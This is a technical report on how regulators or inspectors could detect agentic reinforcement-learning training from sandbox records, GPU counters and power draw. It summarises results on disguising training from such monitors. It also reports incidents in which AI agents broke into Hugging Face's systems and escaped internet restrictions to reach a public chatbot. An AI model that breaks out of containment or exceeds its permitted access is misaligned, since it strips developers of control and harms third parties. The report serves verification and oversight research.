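# Detecting AI agent training from its sandboxes, network traffic and storage

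## How agents are trained and what a monitor has to establish

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, typically by writing commands or code, reading the results and choosing what to do next. Developers train agents largely through agentic reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts thousands of tasks in isolated containers or virtual machines, called sandboxes. A program scores each attempt, and the training software then adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely.

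The model runs on accelerators, chips built for AI computation, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Most sandboxes run on ordinary processors (CPUs). A data center where agents train therefore produces records that measurements of its accelerators miss, including records of when sandboxes start and stop, what passes between them and the accelerators, and which files they load and leave behind. These records could help anyone who has to check what a data center is doing, such as a national regulator or an inspector under an international agreement. Proposals for such checks have so far concentrated on the accelerators, including chip telemetry (measurements of a chip's activity, such as power draw, memory use and utilization). Nobody appears to have published a test of a detector built on sandbox records. For now, what they might reveal has to be inferred from engineering papers by companies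 that run such systems.

### One coding task, from sandbox to new weights

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox platform of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its sample request appears to be for a task like fixing a bug in Sphinx, an open-source program that generates documentation. The training software requests a container with four processor cores and about 4 GB of memory. The container can download Python packages but not JavaScript ones, and it closes after 300 seconds without activity. It starts from an environment image, the stored files (operating system, code, dependencies) that make up the agent's working environment. A container shares the core of its host machine's operating system, so DeepSeek runs security-sensitive tasks in virtual machines, which are more strongly isolated but use more memory and take longer to start.

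In the next phase, the rollout, the current model attempts tasks and so produces training data. The model receives a description of the bug and writes a command, perhaps to list the files in the repository. The sandbox runs the command and returns the output. The model reads that output and everything before it, then writes the next command. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a training system from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reports that an attempt at a task from SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real software bugs, takes 30 to 50 such turns. The paper's mathematics tasks with tools take fewer than five.

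The sandbox keeps its state throughout, including edited files and installed packages. It is almost idle between commands, while the model generates text, which allows Huang and colleagues to place as many as 3,200 containers on a single machine. The accelerators that produce the text, here called generation accelerators, do the same computation as in ordinary inference, where a finished model is run to answer requests.

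When the model stops or runs out of turns, the training software grades the result. For a bug fix, it can run the project's tests, either in the sandbox where the agent worked or in a separate one that the agent could not alter. If tests can't grade the result, a second language model can judge it. The grade is a number called the reward. The full record of one attempt, called the trajectory, consists of the model's outputs, the environment's responses and the reward.

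A pass on one attempt carries little information, because the bug may simply be easy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, deals with this by having the model attempt the same task several times and scoring each attempt against the others. If the rewards in a group are r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage of attempt *i* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

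If two of eight attempts pass (reward 1) and six fail (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the text in the passing attempts more probable and the text in the failing ones less probable, in proportion to these values, while a clipping rule discourages large changes in a single update. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each attempt with that prediction, so it doesn't need repeated attempts at the same task. The difference matters to a monitor because GRPO needs a group of sandboxes with the same starting files.

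The learner is a group of accelerators connected by fast links. It computes the change to the model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The system then copies the updated weights from the learner to the generation accelerators, a step called weight synchronization, and the next rollout begins with a slightly different model. For a model with 32 billion parameters, Gao and colleagues moved 61 GB in 9 to 30 seconds, depending on the network protocol.

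Their system gives each kind of work its own hardware:

| Step | Work | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Start the sandbox | Fetch the environment image, launch the container | CPU cluster |
| Generate commands | Run the current model | GPUs with high computing power for tasks with many turns; GPUs with high memory bandwidth for tasks with few turns and long reasoning |
| Execute commands | Run code, edit files, return output | CPU cluster |
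| Grade the attempt | Run tests or scripts, or consult a judge model | On-demand cloud capacity, with GPUs for judge models |
| Update the weights | Compare attempts, compute the change | GPUs with high computing power and fast links (the learner) |
| Synchronize the weights | Copy the new weights | Network between the two groups of GPUs |

Not every developer divides the work this way. Gao and colleagues list several training frameworks that keep all stages on one GPU cluster, and DeepSeek's platform includes GPU sandboxes for tasks such as testing GPU code. DeepSeek separates training from the sandboxes partly for security. The training code runs on trusted GPU servers, the sandboxes run untrusted, model-written code, and the two may communicate only through a gateway.

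How long each step takes depends on the model and the task. Gao and colleagues timed an 8-billion-parameter model training on SWE-bench tasks with 32 GPUs. A full cycle averaged 366 seconds. Text generation took 54% of that time, the weight update 23% and starting the sandboxes 15%. In cycles where environments failed, the average rose to 513 seconds, and starting sandboxes took up 78% of the rollout. These figures come from only five cycles of each kind with a small model, and the proportions in a frontier run could be quite different. But they show that sandboxes can leave accelerators idle, which gives a developer a practical reason to manage sandboxes closely and keep records of them.

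Rollouts and weight updates can alternate or run at the same time. In synchronous training, each rollout waits for the newest weights, so the generation accelerators are idle during the update and the learner is idle until the slowest attempt finishes. In asynchronous training, the learner works on trajectories from a slightly older version of the model while the generation accelerators produce new ones. This makes the training data somewhat stale, but Gao and colleagues keep the staleness within a set bound. Their asynchronous system completed a training step about twice as fast as a synchronous baseline, though they note that production systems often stay synchronous because it gives the best training results. A synchronous run should produce waves of sandbox activity, whereas an asynchronous run replaces finished attempts continuously and may leave sandboxes suspended across several weight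 updates.

### Rules that might need checking

Much of the work on verifying AI agreements concerns the amount of computation. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give one example goal of verifying that known computing hardware is not carrying out a training run above an agreed size. They focus on pre-training, in which a model first learns from a huge body of text, and add that agreements may later have to cover inference or post-training, the further training that includes agentic reinforcement learning. Their approach would also cover only chips classed as "AI chips". Applied literally, that would exclude most of the machines that run sandboxes.

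*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider set of rules, including a requirement that frontier models pass specified safety tests before wide release. Verifiers would need to confirm that declarations of computing use are accurate, that the declared uses comply with the rules, and that there are no large undeclared uses. The paper proposes six layers of verification. Three rely on features of AI chips or on devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work. Sandbox records would be an addition to this scheme.

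Other proposals would permit AI tools but restrict autonomous agents. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues against building systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would allow tools that lack at least one of the three, and would enforce the restriction partly by capping the computation used to train and run models. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues oppose agents that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints. They think systems that leave people some control balance risk and benefit better. A coding model in a sandbox routinely writes and executes its own code, but within constraints its developer has chosen. This activity alone would not show whether either limit had been crossed, because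 Aguirre's depends on the finished system's combination of properties and Mitchell's on how much control people give up.

OpenAI has already singled out tool use when restricting its own models. In July 2026 its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any workload that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet. It later readmitted workloads one at a time. In September an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI responded by pausing other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI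 pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

OpenAI said in October that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models on October 1, eleven days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The OpenAI statements it quotes do not mention evaluation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the same date and adds that OpenAI had tightened security and barred internet access.

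The pause was voluntary, and no outside inspector had the job of confirming it. It is still a useful test case, because its wording leaves open what an inspector would have looked for. If "with tool-use" qualifies only inference, all training of the most capable models had to stop, with or without sandboxes. If it also qualifies training and evaluation, a run without tools could have continued. On either reading, smaller models could go on using sandboxes, and an inspector could not tell from a count of active sandboxes which model was sending the commands. Before it restarted training, OpenAI also had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. An inspector who treated every busy sandbox as a sign of training could have mistaken this security exercise for a breach of the pause.

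### Three questions to keep apart

The rules above differ in what a monitor must establish. For some, it must find out whether anyone is training a model at all. For others, it must find out how much of the computing is used for that training, or whether the model being trained is an agent. Evidence that settles one of these questions can be useless for another.

Training changes a model's weights as a result of its work, so the most direct signs are the learner's activity and the regular arrival of new weights at the generation accelerators. Sandbox activity alone is poor evidence of training, because periodic evaluation looks similar. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the model works in the same kind of environment and produces the same kind of trajectory, but the developer uses the result to measure ability and leaves the weights alone. A deployed agent, which works for users without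 its weights changing as a result, can also spend hours in a sandbox. Someone with access only to chip telemetry would have to use workload classification, which is inferring the kind of job from measurements without reading its data. Scher and Thiergart expect classification from power draw and similar measurements to be difficult when a well-resourced state is trying to defeat it.

To measure how much computing goes to training, a data center would keep a register of what its chips did, and a verifier would check the entries. The two would then establish whether the remaining unverified chip-hours are enough for a violation. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. Agentic training makes it harder because so much of the work looks like inference. In the 8-billion-parameter run that Gao and colleagues timed, generation took more than twice as long as the weight update. Counting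 only the learner's hours as training would therefore omit most of the accelerator time the run needed, but counting all generation in the data center would include work done for customers. Sandbox records might help separate the two kinds of generation if they could link particular sandboxes to a particular training job. They cannot show the total accelerator time used for training, because a sandbox's processor time has no fixed relation to the accelerator time spent on its commands.

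Sandboxes are most useful for determining whether the model in training is an agent. A model learning to act needs an environment that responds to its actions, unlike pre-training on text or reinforcement learning on mathematics problems where a script compares the final answer with a key. If a monitor already knows from other evidence that a training run is under way, and can connect that run to sandboxes that stay open for dozens of turns and keep their state between commands, agentic training is the natural explanation. The presence of sandboxes alone is not enough, even when training is known to be under way, because developers also use them to grade code that a model has written in a single attempt.

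A monitor can firmly establish that a developer is training an agent without knowing whether the agent is general. A company training a model only to repair software would still need thousands of containers. The variety of training tasks is a somewhat better clue. Huang and colleagues' platform supports software engineering, security tasks, desktop computer use and Android devices, and a single run that used all of these would suggest broader ambitions than a run on code repositories alone. But a platform can serve many separate projects, and training on varied tasks does not guarantee broad ability. Establishing generality requires testing the trained model, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate part of verification from accounting for computing use.

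Whether the agent is prohibited also depends on the text of the rule, the model's size or abilities, any exemption or safety approval, and how much freedom the agent will have once people use it. A training sandbox contains little evidence of that freedom, because the developer can add or remove a requirement for human approval after training. Sandboxes are also a safety measure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states of its research stage that "We train, test, and use models in sandboxed environments", and describes virtual machines and network barriers as further layers of containment. A rule that treated sandboxes as suspicious in themselves would put developers who isolate their models at a disadvantage to those who run them with less protection.

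## What chip measurements show and what they leave open

Until mid-2026, workload classification had been shown to work only in data centers whose operators cooperated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and cited 95% accuracy at recognizing AI training when nobody was hiding it. It found no systematic test against deliberate evasion and no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power consumption. Three papers have since reported figures for both, one of them based only on simulations.

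### The chip's own counters

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine counters that NVIDIA GPUs already provide. They measure how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data moving to and from the host computer. Reading them once a second does not measurably slow the job or give access to the model's weights, data or code.

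The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-center GPU. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work or idle time, including scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as average power and how regularly memory use rose and fell. A random forest, a method in which many decision trees vote on a label, then learned to separate training from everything else. For actual use, they propose a version that first decides whether a job is AI work, and then whether it is training or inference. The second step uses the rhythm and shape of the signals rather than absolute power and memory levels, so it depends less on which chip or AI model is running.

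The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly when tested on runs left out of its training data. It missed 1.1% of the windows that contained training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. In a data center that did no training, it would raise about 300 false alarms for every 10,000 windows, if the workloads resembled those in the test collection. An inspector can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but will then miss more training.

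The method should work because training uses roughly three times as much energy as generating the same amount of text. Generating text needs only a forward pass, the calculation that turns input into output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. An operator can spread the energy use over time or train less, but this kind of training always needs a backward pass.

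Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training as other work, over five rounds of inventing new disguises and retraining the classifier. The classifier always detected disguises that were in its training data. It detected 95.2% of unfamiliar disguises on average, or 92.2% including attacks built with inside knowledge of an earlier classifier. Those attacks were the hardest to detect, with average detection rates of 43% and 87% for the two kinds. Disguised training spread over several GPUs was much easier to detect, at 99.6% or better. But these tests used at most eight GPUs in one machine, and the inference runs did not include a service with many simultaneous users. All the results assume that the operator cannot falsify the counters.

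### Power measured from outside

An inspector can measure the chip's electricity supply instead of relying on its counters. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 GPU and sampled it ten million times a second. They collected 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier, tested on models that were not in its training data, sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Accuracy was still about 95% at only 38,000 samples a second.

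The most recognizable part of training was the optimizer update, the last stage of a training step, when the system applies the calculated changes to the weights. Power draw dips in a characteristic way during the update, probably because the speed of moving data in and out of memory limits how much work the processor can do. Inference has no optimizer update. Gargiulo and Kulp set up their recordings so that every training trace contained at least one complete update. They tested four ways of disguising training. When the classifier had not seen the hardest disguise before, its detection rate on it fell to between 48% and 88%, but adding a rule that checks for the dip raised the rate to at least 98%. The four disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69% in the models for which the paper reports a slowdown.

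Metering a building's power supply would be far easier than putting a probe on every GPU. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for signs of training in that supply. When many GPUs train one model, they compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the whole group's power rises and falls in step. The frequency drifts as hardware slows down or heats up, so the paper adapts a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. With moderate drift, the detection rate of a simpler test for a fixed frequency fell from 98% to 23%.

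These recordings all came from a computer model of a data center. Kimpson and colleagues based its training component on published measurements, but they designed the inference component themselves and have not checked it against real power traces. This matters for the false-alarm rate because the method detects any regular cycle, whatever its cause. In a separate test, they simulated five loads that were not training but had a similar cycle, including inference requests arriving at regular intervals. Several classifiers, each tuned to a 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary inference, labelled each of the five as training at least 97% of the time.

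The most effective disguise hid training from the building's meter in 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the detection method still flagged 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In small experiments, the operator needed 93% more computation to train the model equally well while using the disguise. It is unknown whether frontier models would require a similar increase.

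### No reinforcement learning in the test data

These results are encouraging for a monitor looking for conventional training, but none of the three papers includes reinforcement learning among its workloads.

| Study | Training examples | Inference examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 180 supervised runs, 224 runs of two kinds of distributed training, 42 low-rank fine-tuning runs, 421 disguised runs | 264 language-model runs, 49 image-classification runs, 39 of other kinds, such as speech recognition |
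| Gargiulo and Kulp | 170 traces each of full fine-tuning, low-rank fine-tuning and gradient accumulation, plus 680 disguised traces | 170 traces of models processing input text |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated large training runs, smaller runs and fine-tuning | Simulated language-model service |

(Low-rank fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest alone. Gradient accumulation processes several batches of data before each optimizer update.)

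The four groups in Rahman and Tajdari's row add up to all 867 training runs, so there is no miscellaneous category that could contain reinforcement learning. The closest thing to it in the collection is some of their disguised runs, which mix weight updates with inference on the same GPU. But these runs imitate a service that secretly trains, and they use no sandbox or other environment.

Gargiulo and Kulp's inference traces are also incomplete, because they contain only prefill-style work. In prefill, a language model processes the whole input at once, which requires a lot of computation. It then writes the answer piece by piece in a second phase, decoding, which depends more on memory speed. An agent attempting a task does both repeatedly, so Gargiulo and Kulp's 97% applies to a comparison that rarely arises in agent training.

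### How an agent's training run would look

The learner would probably still be recognizable, because it performs backward passes and optimizer updates like any other training job, but its timing differs. Gao and colleagues describe a week-long production run on more than 3,000 GPUs, in which Alibaba trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for its coding product, Qoder. The learner spent up to 62% of an iteration waiting for enough finished attempts, and the longest iteration lasted an hour and a half. A monitor who took only a brief sample could easily find the learner idle.

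Short recordings can also miss the optimizer update. In the 366-second test cycle on software-repair tasks, the weight update took about 84 seconds. If the learner applied only one optimizer update in that time, most five-second power traces from that period would miss it. They would still contain backward passes, but it is unknown how well Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier would do with those alone. Continuous monitoring would largely solve both problems.

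Generation accelerators are harder to identify as part of a training run, and they outnumber the training accelerators. The Qoder run used five generation GPUs for every training GPU. Assuming exactly 3,000 GPUs and ignoring any used for grading, about 500 were updating the model and 2,500 were running it. Most of the smaller experiments used 32 GPUs for training and 96 for generation. The generation GPUs there ran vLLM, a standard program for serving language models. They performed only forward passes, so the energy argument that makes training hard to disguise doesn't apply to them.

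A perfect classifier would then label 500 GPUs as training and 2,500 as inference. The same labels would fit a company that fine-tunes a model on ordinary text with 500 GPUs and serves customers with the other 2,500. They would also fit reinforcement learning on math problems without a sandbox. The model is learning to act in an environment in only one of these three cases, and the labels do not distinguish it from the other two.

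If we again assume exactly 3,000 GPUs, a week-long run uses about 500,000 GPU-hours, of which the learner accounts for about 84,000. A compute register based on the classifier's labels would record the other 420,000 as inference.

The building's power meter could have trouble even with the learner. Kimpson and colleagues usually gave the main training run 90% of the AI workload's power. They also reduced its share to as little as 20% and still detected every run, but the power it gave up went to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs. With a 1:5 split the learner would have about 17% if all the GPUs drew equal power, and nearly all of the rest would be generation, which fluctuates irregularly and could mask the learner's cycle. Nobody has tried this combination. (Kimpson and colleagues restrict their method to "synchronous" training, meaning that the learner's GPUs finish each step together.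 Reinforcement learning can meet that condition even when its rollouts and weight updates overlap.)

Some frameworks instead let a developer run generation and training on the same GPUs. If the two phases took the same shares of time as in the test cycle, each GPU would generate text for a little over three minutes and then update the model for about a minute and a half. A classifier using 30-second windows should label the second period as training. A monitor could then attribute all of those GPUs to a training job, which would mostly solve the accounting problem. But the record would still resemble that of a developer who fine-tunes a model and stops regularly to test it.

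### Clues a better classifier might use

The obvious remedy is to add examples of reinforcement learning to the classifier's training data. GPUs that generate outputs for reinforcement learning run the same program as GPUs that serve users, so the classifier would have to tell them apart by their pattern of work over time.

A possible sign of training is a pause that many GPUs share. When new weights are ready, Gao and colleagues' system stops accepting generation requests, replaces the weights on all generation GPUs and then rebuilds the stored intermediate results of unfinished attempts. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the weight transfer held up generation for 9.6 seconds. Counters read once a second should show a drop in activity on many GPUs at once, followed by a burst of computation. A company running an ordinary service has little reason to replace weights every few minutes, although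 it would do so when releasing a new version of its model. Detecting the shared pause requires comparing many GPUs, and Rahman and Tajdari's experiments used at most eight.

The balance between prefill and decoding might show whether the model is taking many turns. Because an agent rereads its growing history at every turn, a task with many turns is heavy on prefill. On a game that takes 20 to 100 turns, Gao and colleagues found that two H800 GPUs, which have more computing power, took as little as 53% of the time that six H20 GPUs did. On mathematics tasks with fewer than five turns and long reasoning, the H20s, which have faster memory, took 49% to 79% of the H800s' time. A difference that large could well be visible in a chip's processor and memory counters. But a deployed agent can take just as many turns, so the balance doesn't show whether the model is being trained.

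Regular interruptions and a many-turn workload would together suggest agent training more strongly than either would alone. No published classifier uses the combination, and it would still not identify the environment. The GPUs wait for sandboxes to start for about 53 seconds of the software-repair cycle. During that time the GPU counters record only that the chips are idle, and the reason for the delay is in the CPU cluster's records.

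## Estimating how many sandboxes and processors to look for

A monitor can interpret the CPU cluster's records better by knowing roughly how large a sandbox fleet to expect. The fleet's size also determines who could notice it. An inspector walking through the building might see a hall full of processors, or a supplier might infer it from the orders, but hardly anyone outside the company would know if agent training took only half a rack. Several companies have published enough figures for a rough estimate.

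### From attempts to processors

The estimate starts from the number of attempts in flight, meaning those that have started but not finished. Each needs at least one sandbox, so:

processors requested = attempts in flight × processors per sandbox

memory requested = attempts in flight × memory per sandbox

processors busy = processors requested × share actually used

Some operators reserve everything a sandbox requests, so they need enough hardware to cover the first two totals. Others overcommit, promising more than their servers contain and relying on most sandboxes being idle. These operators need little more hardware than the sandboxes actually use.

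Grading adds to these totals. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox service that Amazon uses to train coding agents. In a short test of the current version, the system graded 640 attempts and created 1,281 sandboxes, about two per attempt. It keeps the agent's sandbox open until the grading sandbox has finished its tests, so an attempt occupies both during grading.

The developer's training configuration normally sets the number of attempts in flight. A monitor who can't see the configuration can use Little's law, a result from the study of queues:

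average number present = arrival rate × average stay

If two customers a minute enter a shop and stay for ten minutes each, the shop contains 20 customers on average. This relationship, Little's law, holds even if customers arrive irregularly, as long as the averages cover a long enough period. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) uses it to calculate how fast a system produces training data, dividing the number of attempts in progress by the time each one takes. In one of the paper's experiments, 192 generation GPUs produced 1.95 finished attempts a second. Assuming each attempt took ten minutes, about 1,170 were in progress at once. The actual number would have been higher, because the system discarded 60% of the attempts it started.

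The number of GPUs offers another way to estimate. GPU memory limits how many attempts a system can work on at once, because it must hold the intermediate results the model needs to continue each unfinished attempt. Developers also have a reason not to run far fewer attempts than the GPUs can handle, since doing so can slow training. When *Venus RL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) limited the number of sandboxes available to a 32-GPU training system, training ran at 81% of its normal speed with 320 sandboxes and at 51% with 256.

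| Run | GPUs | Attempts in flight | Attempts per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, first stage of a coding run | 56 | 96 | 1.7 |
| Yan and colleagues, 40-step test runs | 16 | 48 | 3 |
| Chen and colleagues, second stage | 72 | 256 | 3.6 |
| Yan and colleagues, 27 simultaneous production runs | 432 | 1,728 | 4 |
| Chen and colleagues, third stage | 72 | 360 | 5 |
| Yan and colleagues, test of grading sandboxes | 16 | 128 | 8 |
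| Zhang and colleagues, number needed for full speed | 32 | more than 320 | more than 10 |

If these ratios hold for larger runs, a 3,000-GPU run like Alibaba's would have between 5,000 and 30,000 attempts under way at once, or slightly more. The evidence for this range comes from much smaller runs. The number of attempts per GPU falls when attempts are longer, because they take up more GPU memory, and rises with faster GPUs that have more memory.

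### A 16-GPU run at Amazon

The Amazon run with 128 attempts in flight used 16 B200 GPUs, half for the learner and half for generation. Each sandbox requested 8 GiB of memory and two virtual CPUs (vCPUs), each of which is usually one of the two threads that a processor core can run at once. The run therefore requested 256 vCPUs and 1 TiB of memory, not counting grading sandboxes.

Actual use was probably far lower. In a separate sample from various users at Amazon, 198 sandboxes used on average 10.5% of the processor capacity and 1.9% of the memory they requested. At those rates, the run would keep about 27 vCPUs busy and use about 20 GiB of memory. The low processor use is consistent with Yan and colleagues' finding that sandboxes in two of their production campaigns spent 74% to 91% of their lifetimes waiting for the model's next action.

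The whole fleet could fit inside the GPU servers. Sixteen GPUs normally occupy two servers with eight GPUs each. The servers that Zhang and colleagues used, which have an older generation of NVIDIA GPUs, each contain 180 processor cores and 1.8 TB of memory, so two would have 360 cores and 3.6 TB. Even if each vCPU took up a full core, the sandboxes would need 71% of the cores and 31% of the memory. With two vCPUs to a core, there would also be room for a grading sandbox alongside every attempt.

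The same would be true of a much larger run, because eight attempts per GPU means 64 sandboxes per server, which request 128 vCPUs and 512 GiB whether the run has two servers or 2,000. On paper, a developer could therefore train agents at any scale without a separate CPU server.

In practice, sandboxes would have to compete with the training software for this capacity. Two of the runs that Chen and colleagues describe kept part of the learner's data in the servers' ordinary memory, and one of them also reserved 1 TB per server for the model's intermediate results. Security is another obstacle, and was one of DeepSeek's reasons for separating sandboxes from training. Amazon put its sandboxes on separate CPU servers with 96 vCPUs each. The server type with the least memory has enough vCPUs for 46 of these sandboxes but only enough memory for 21. The run would have filled seven such servers,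 or three if memory were not the limit.

The size of the sandboxes matters as much as their number. Amazon's production peak was 11,858 sandboxes at once, but each requested only a tenth of a vCPU and 128 MiB of memory, for a total of about 1,190 vCPUs. The 1,728 coding attempts in the table, at the usual two vCPUs each, requested nearly three times as many vCPUs.

### DeepSeek's 380,000 sandboxes

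DeepSeek's platform is much larger. Huang and colleagues report that one of its units has almost 160 servers, with a total of 30,000 processor cores and about 250 TB of memory. On a typical day it runs about 3 million sandboxes, with a peak of about 380,000 at once. That averages about 188 cores and 1.6 TB of memory per server. Servers in DeepSeek's test cluster have two 96-core processors and 1.5 TB each, so the production servers are probably similar.

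Little's law gives an estimate of the average number of sandboxes open at once. Three million sandboxes a day is 34.7 a second, and the median container stays open for 17.4 minutes, or 1,044 seconds. Multiplying the rate by the duration gives about 36,000.

This figure is almost certainly too low, because the law uses the mean stay, and the median doesn't reflect how long the longest stays are. One container in a hundred lasts more than three hours, and these alone add at least 1.8 minutes to the mean. A mean stay of half an hour would give an average of 62,500 sandboxes, and a mean of an hour would give 125,000. However, the daily total could include brief function calls that the published lifetimes leave out, which would make 36,000 too high. This effect is unlikely to be large, because Huang and colleagues say that containers and microVMs (small, fast-starting virtual machines) account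 for most sandboxes.

Even an average of 125,000 is only a third of the peak. Training jobs request sandboxes in bursts, so a monitor who plans for the average could badly underestimate how many will be open at the peak.

The opposite mistake is to assume that DeepSeek has all the hardware its sandboxes request. If all 380,000 sandboxes at the peak had asked for the four cores and 4 GB of the Sphinx example, they would have requested 1.5 million cores, 50 times what the unit contains, and six times its memory. Many sandboxes probably request less. But DeepSeek can overcommit heavily, because about 90% of its sandboxes use no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request. At the peak, the unit had about 13 sandboxes for every core. (It can send some of the overflow to rented cloud machines, so the ratio on its own servers may have been lower.)

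Amazon doesn't overcommit its servers for these sandboxes, so it needs far more servers than DeepSeek to run the same number. Suppose a 3,000-GPU run has 15,000 attempts running at once, or five per GPU. At Amazon's density of 21 sandboxes per server, the run would need 715 servers. At DeepSeek's peak density of about 2,400, it would need seven. Most of the gap comes from overcommitting, though DeepSeek also has larger servers and some lighter tasks in its mix.

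Zhang and colleagues measured how memory allocation affects the number of sandboxes that fit on one type of server. With 400 GiB available for sandboxes, a server held 100 when the system reserved the full memory each one requested, 743 when it counted only memory in use, and 905 when sandboxes also shared identical pages of memory. All the sandboxes started from the same template, which makes sharing easier than in a run with many different tasks.

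Processors also limit how many sandboxes a server can run. Each of these sandboxes requested two vCPUs, and the production server that the paper describes has 128. If the sandboxes were as busy as Amazon's, 905 of them would need about 190 vCPUs, so the server could run only about 600. A monitor therefore needs to know how busy the sandboxes are before estimating their number from the hardware.

*Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, runs millions of sandboxes a day for agent training. It doesn't give the number of servers or how long each sandbox stays open. If Tencent's sandboxes stayed open as long as DeepSeek's median container, every million a day would mean about 12,000 open on average. That would make Tencent's operation broadly similar in scale to DeepSeek's unit. By comparison,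 Amazon's coding campaigns created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks, or about 220,000 a day.

### Racks and power

None of these papers gives the power consumption of the sandbox servers, so the table below uses round numbers. It assumes 20 CPU servers to a rack, drawing 0.5 kW each for Amazon's 96-vCPU machines and 1 kW each for DeepSeek's larger ones. It also assumes four eight-GPU servers to a rack and 1.5 kW per GPU, including the GPU's share of the power used by the rest of the server. DeepSeek doesn't report how many GPUs its unit serves, so the 10,000 in the table is illustrative.

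| Fleet | CPU servers | CPU racks | CPU power | GPUs | GPU racks | GPU power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Amazon run, 128 attempts | 3–7 | less than half of one | 1.5–3.5 kW | 16 | half of one | 24 kW |
| 27 Amazon runs, 1,728 attempts | 38–83 | 2–5 | 19–42 kW | 432 | 14 | 650 kW |
| One DeepSeek unit | 160 | 8 | 160 kW | 10,000 (assumed) | 313 | 15 MW |

In the DeepSeek example, the sandbox servers draw about 1% as much power as the GPUs. They draw 3% to 6% as much for the 27 Amazon runs and 6% to 15% as much for the single run. If DeepSeek's unit served only 2,000 GPUs, its figure would rise to about 5%. These figures leave out grading sandboxes that overlap with the agent's own, and they count a server's full assumed power even when its sandboxes are mostly idle.

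The 27 Amazon runs used 54 GPU servers and may have needed as many as 83 CPU servers. An inspector would detect the CPU servers more easily by counting machines than by reading the electricity bill, where they would barely be noticeable.

DeepSeek's whole platform is bigger than one unit. Huang and colleagues mention that its storage system serves a cluster with hundreds of thousands of processor cores. If this means at least 200,000 cores, and the servers are all of the same type, there are more than 1,000 servers. They would fill about 50 racks and draw about 1 MW, which is noticeable but still modest compared with a large GPU cluster.

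### What sandboxes cost

Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes in three of their production campaigns cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs. They base this on public rental prices of $160.65 an hour for eight B200 GPUs (about $20 per GPU) and $4.75 an hour for a CPU server with 96 vCPUs and 192 GiB of memory.

An ordinary sandbox uses two of the server's 96 vCPUs, so its share of the server's price is about 10 cents an hour. Measured by memory, it uses 8 of the 192 GiB, so its share is about 20 cents. The campaigns averaged 3.3 to 3.75 open sandboxes per GPU in use, which comes to 33 to 37 cents per GPU-hour by processor share, or 65 to 74 cents by memory share. Amazon's researchers then added 2% to 7% for repeated tests and evaluation to get their range.

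The estimate doesn't include servers that sit idle between runs, and a developer can easily use more processor time than estimated. In one experiment, Amazon kept grading sandboxes ready so that finished attempts wouldn't have to wait, which multiplied the reserved processor time by about 2.5.

Zhang and colleagues report that sandboxes accounted for more than 60% of their production system's costs over three months, excluding GPUs. If non-GPU costs were 5% of the total, sandboxes would make up about 3%, which is close to Amazon's estimate. The paper doesn't give the total cost, so the two figures can't be compared directly. It also reports that packing sandboxes more tightly can cut their cost by up to 89%, which matches the increase from 100 to 905 sandboxes per server.

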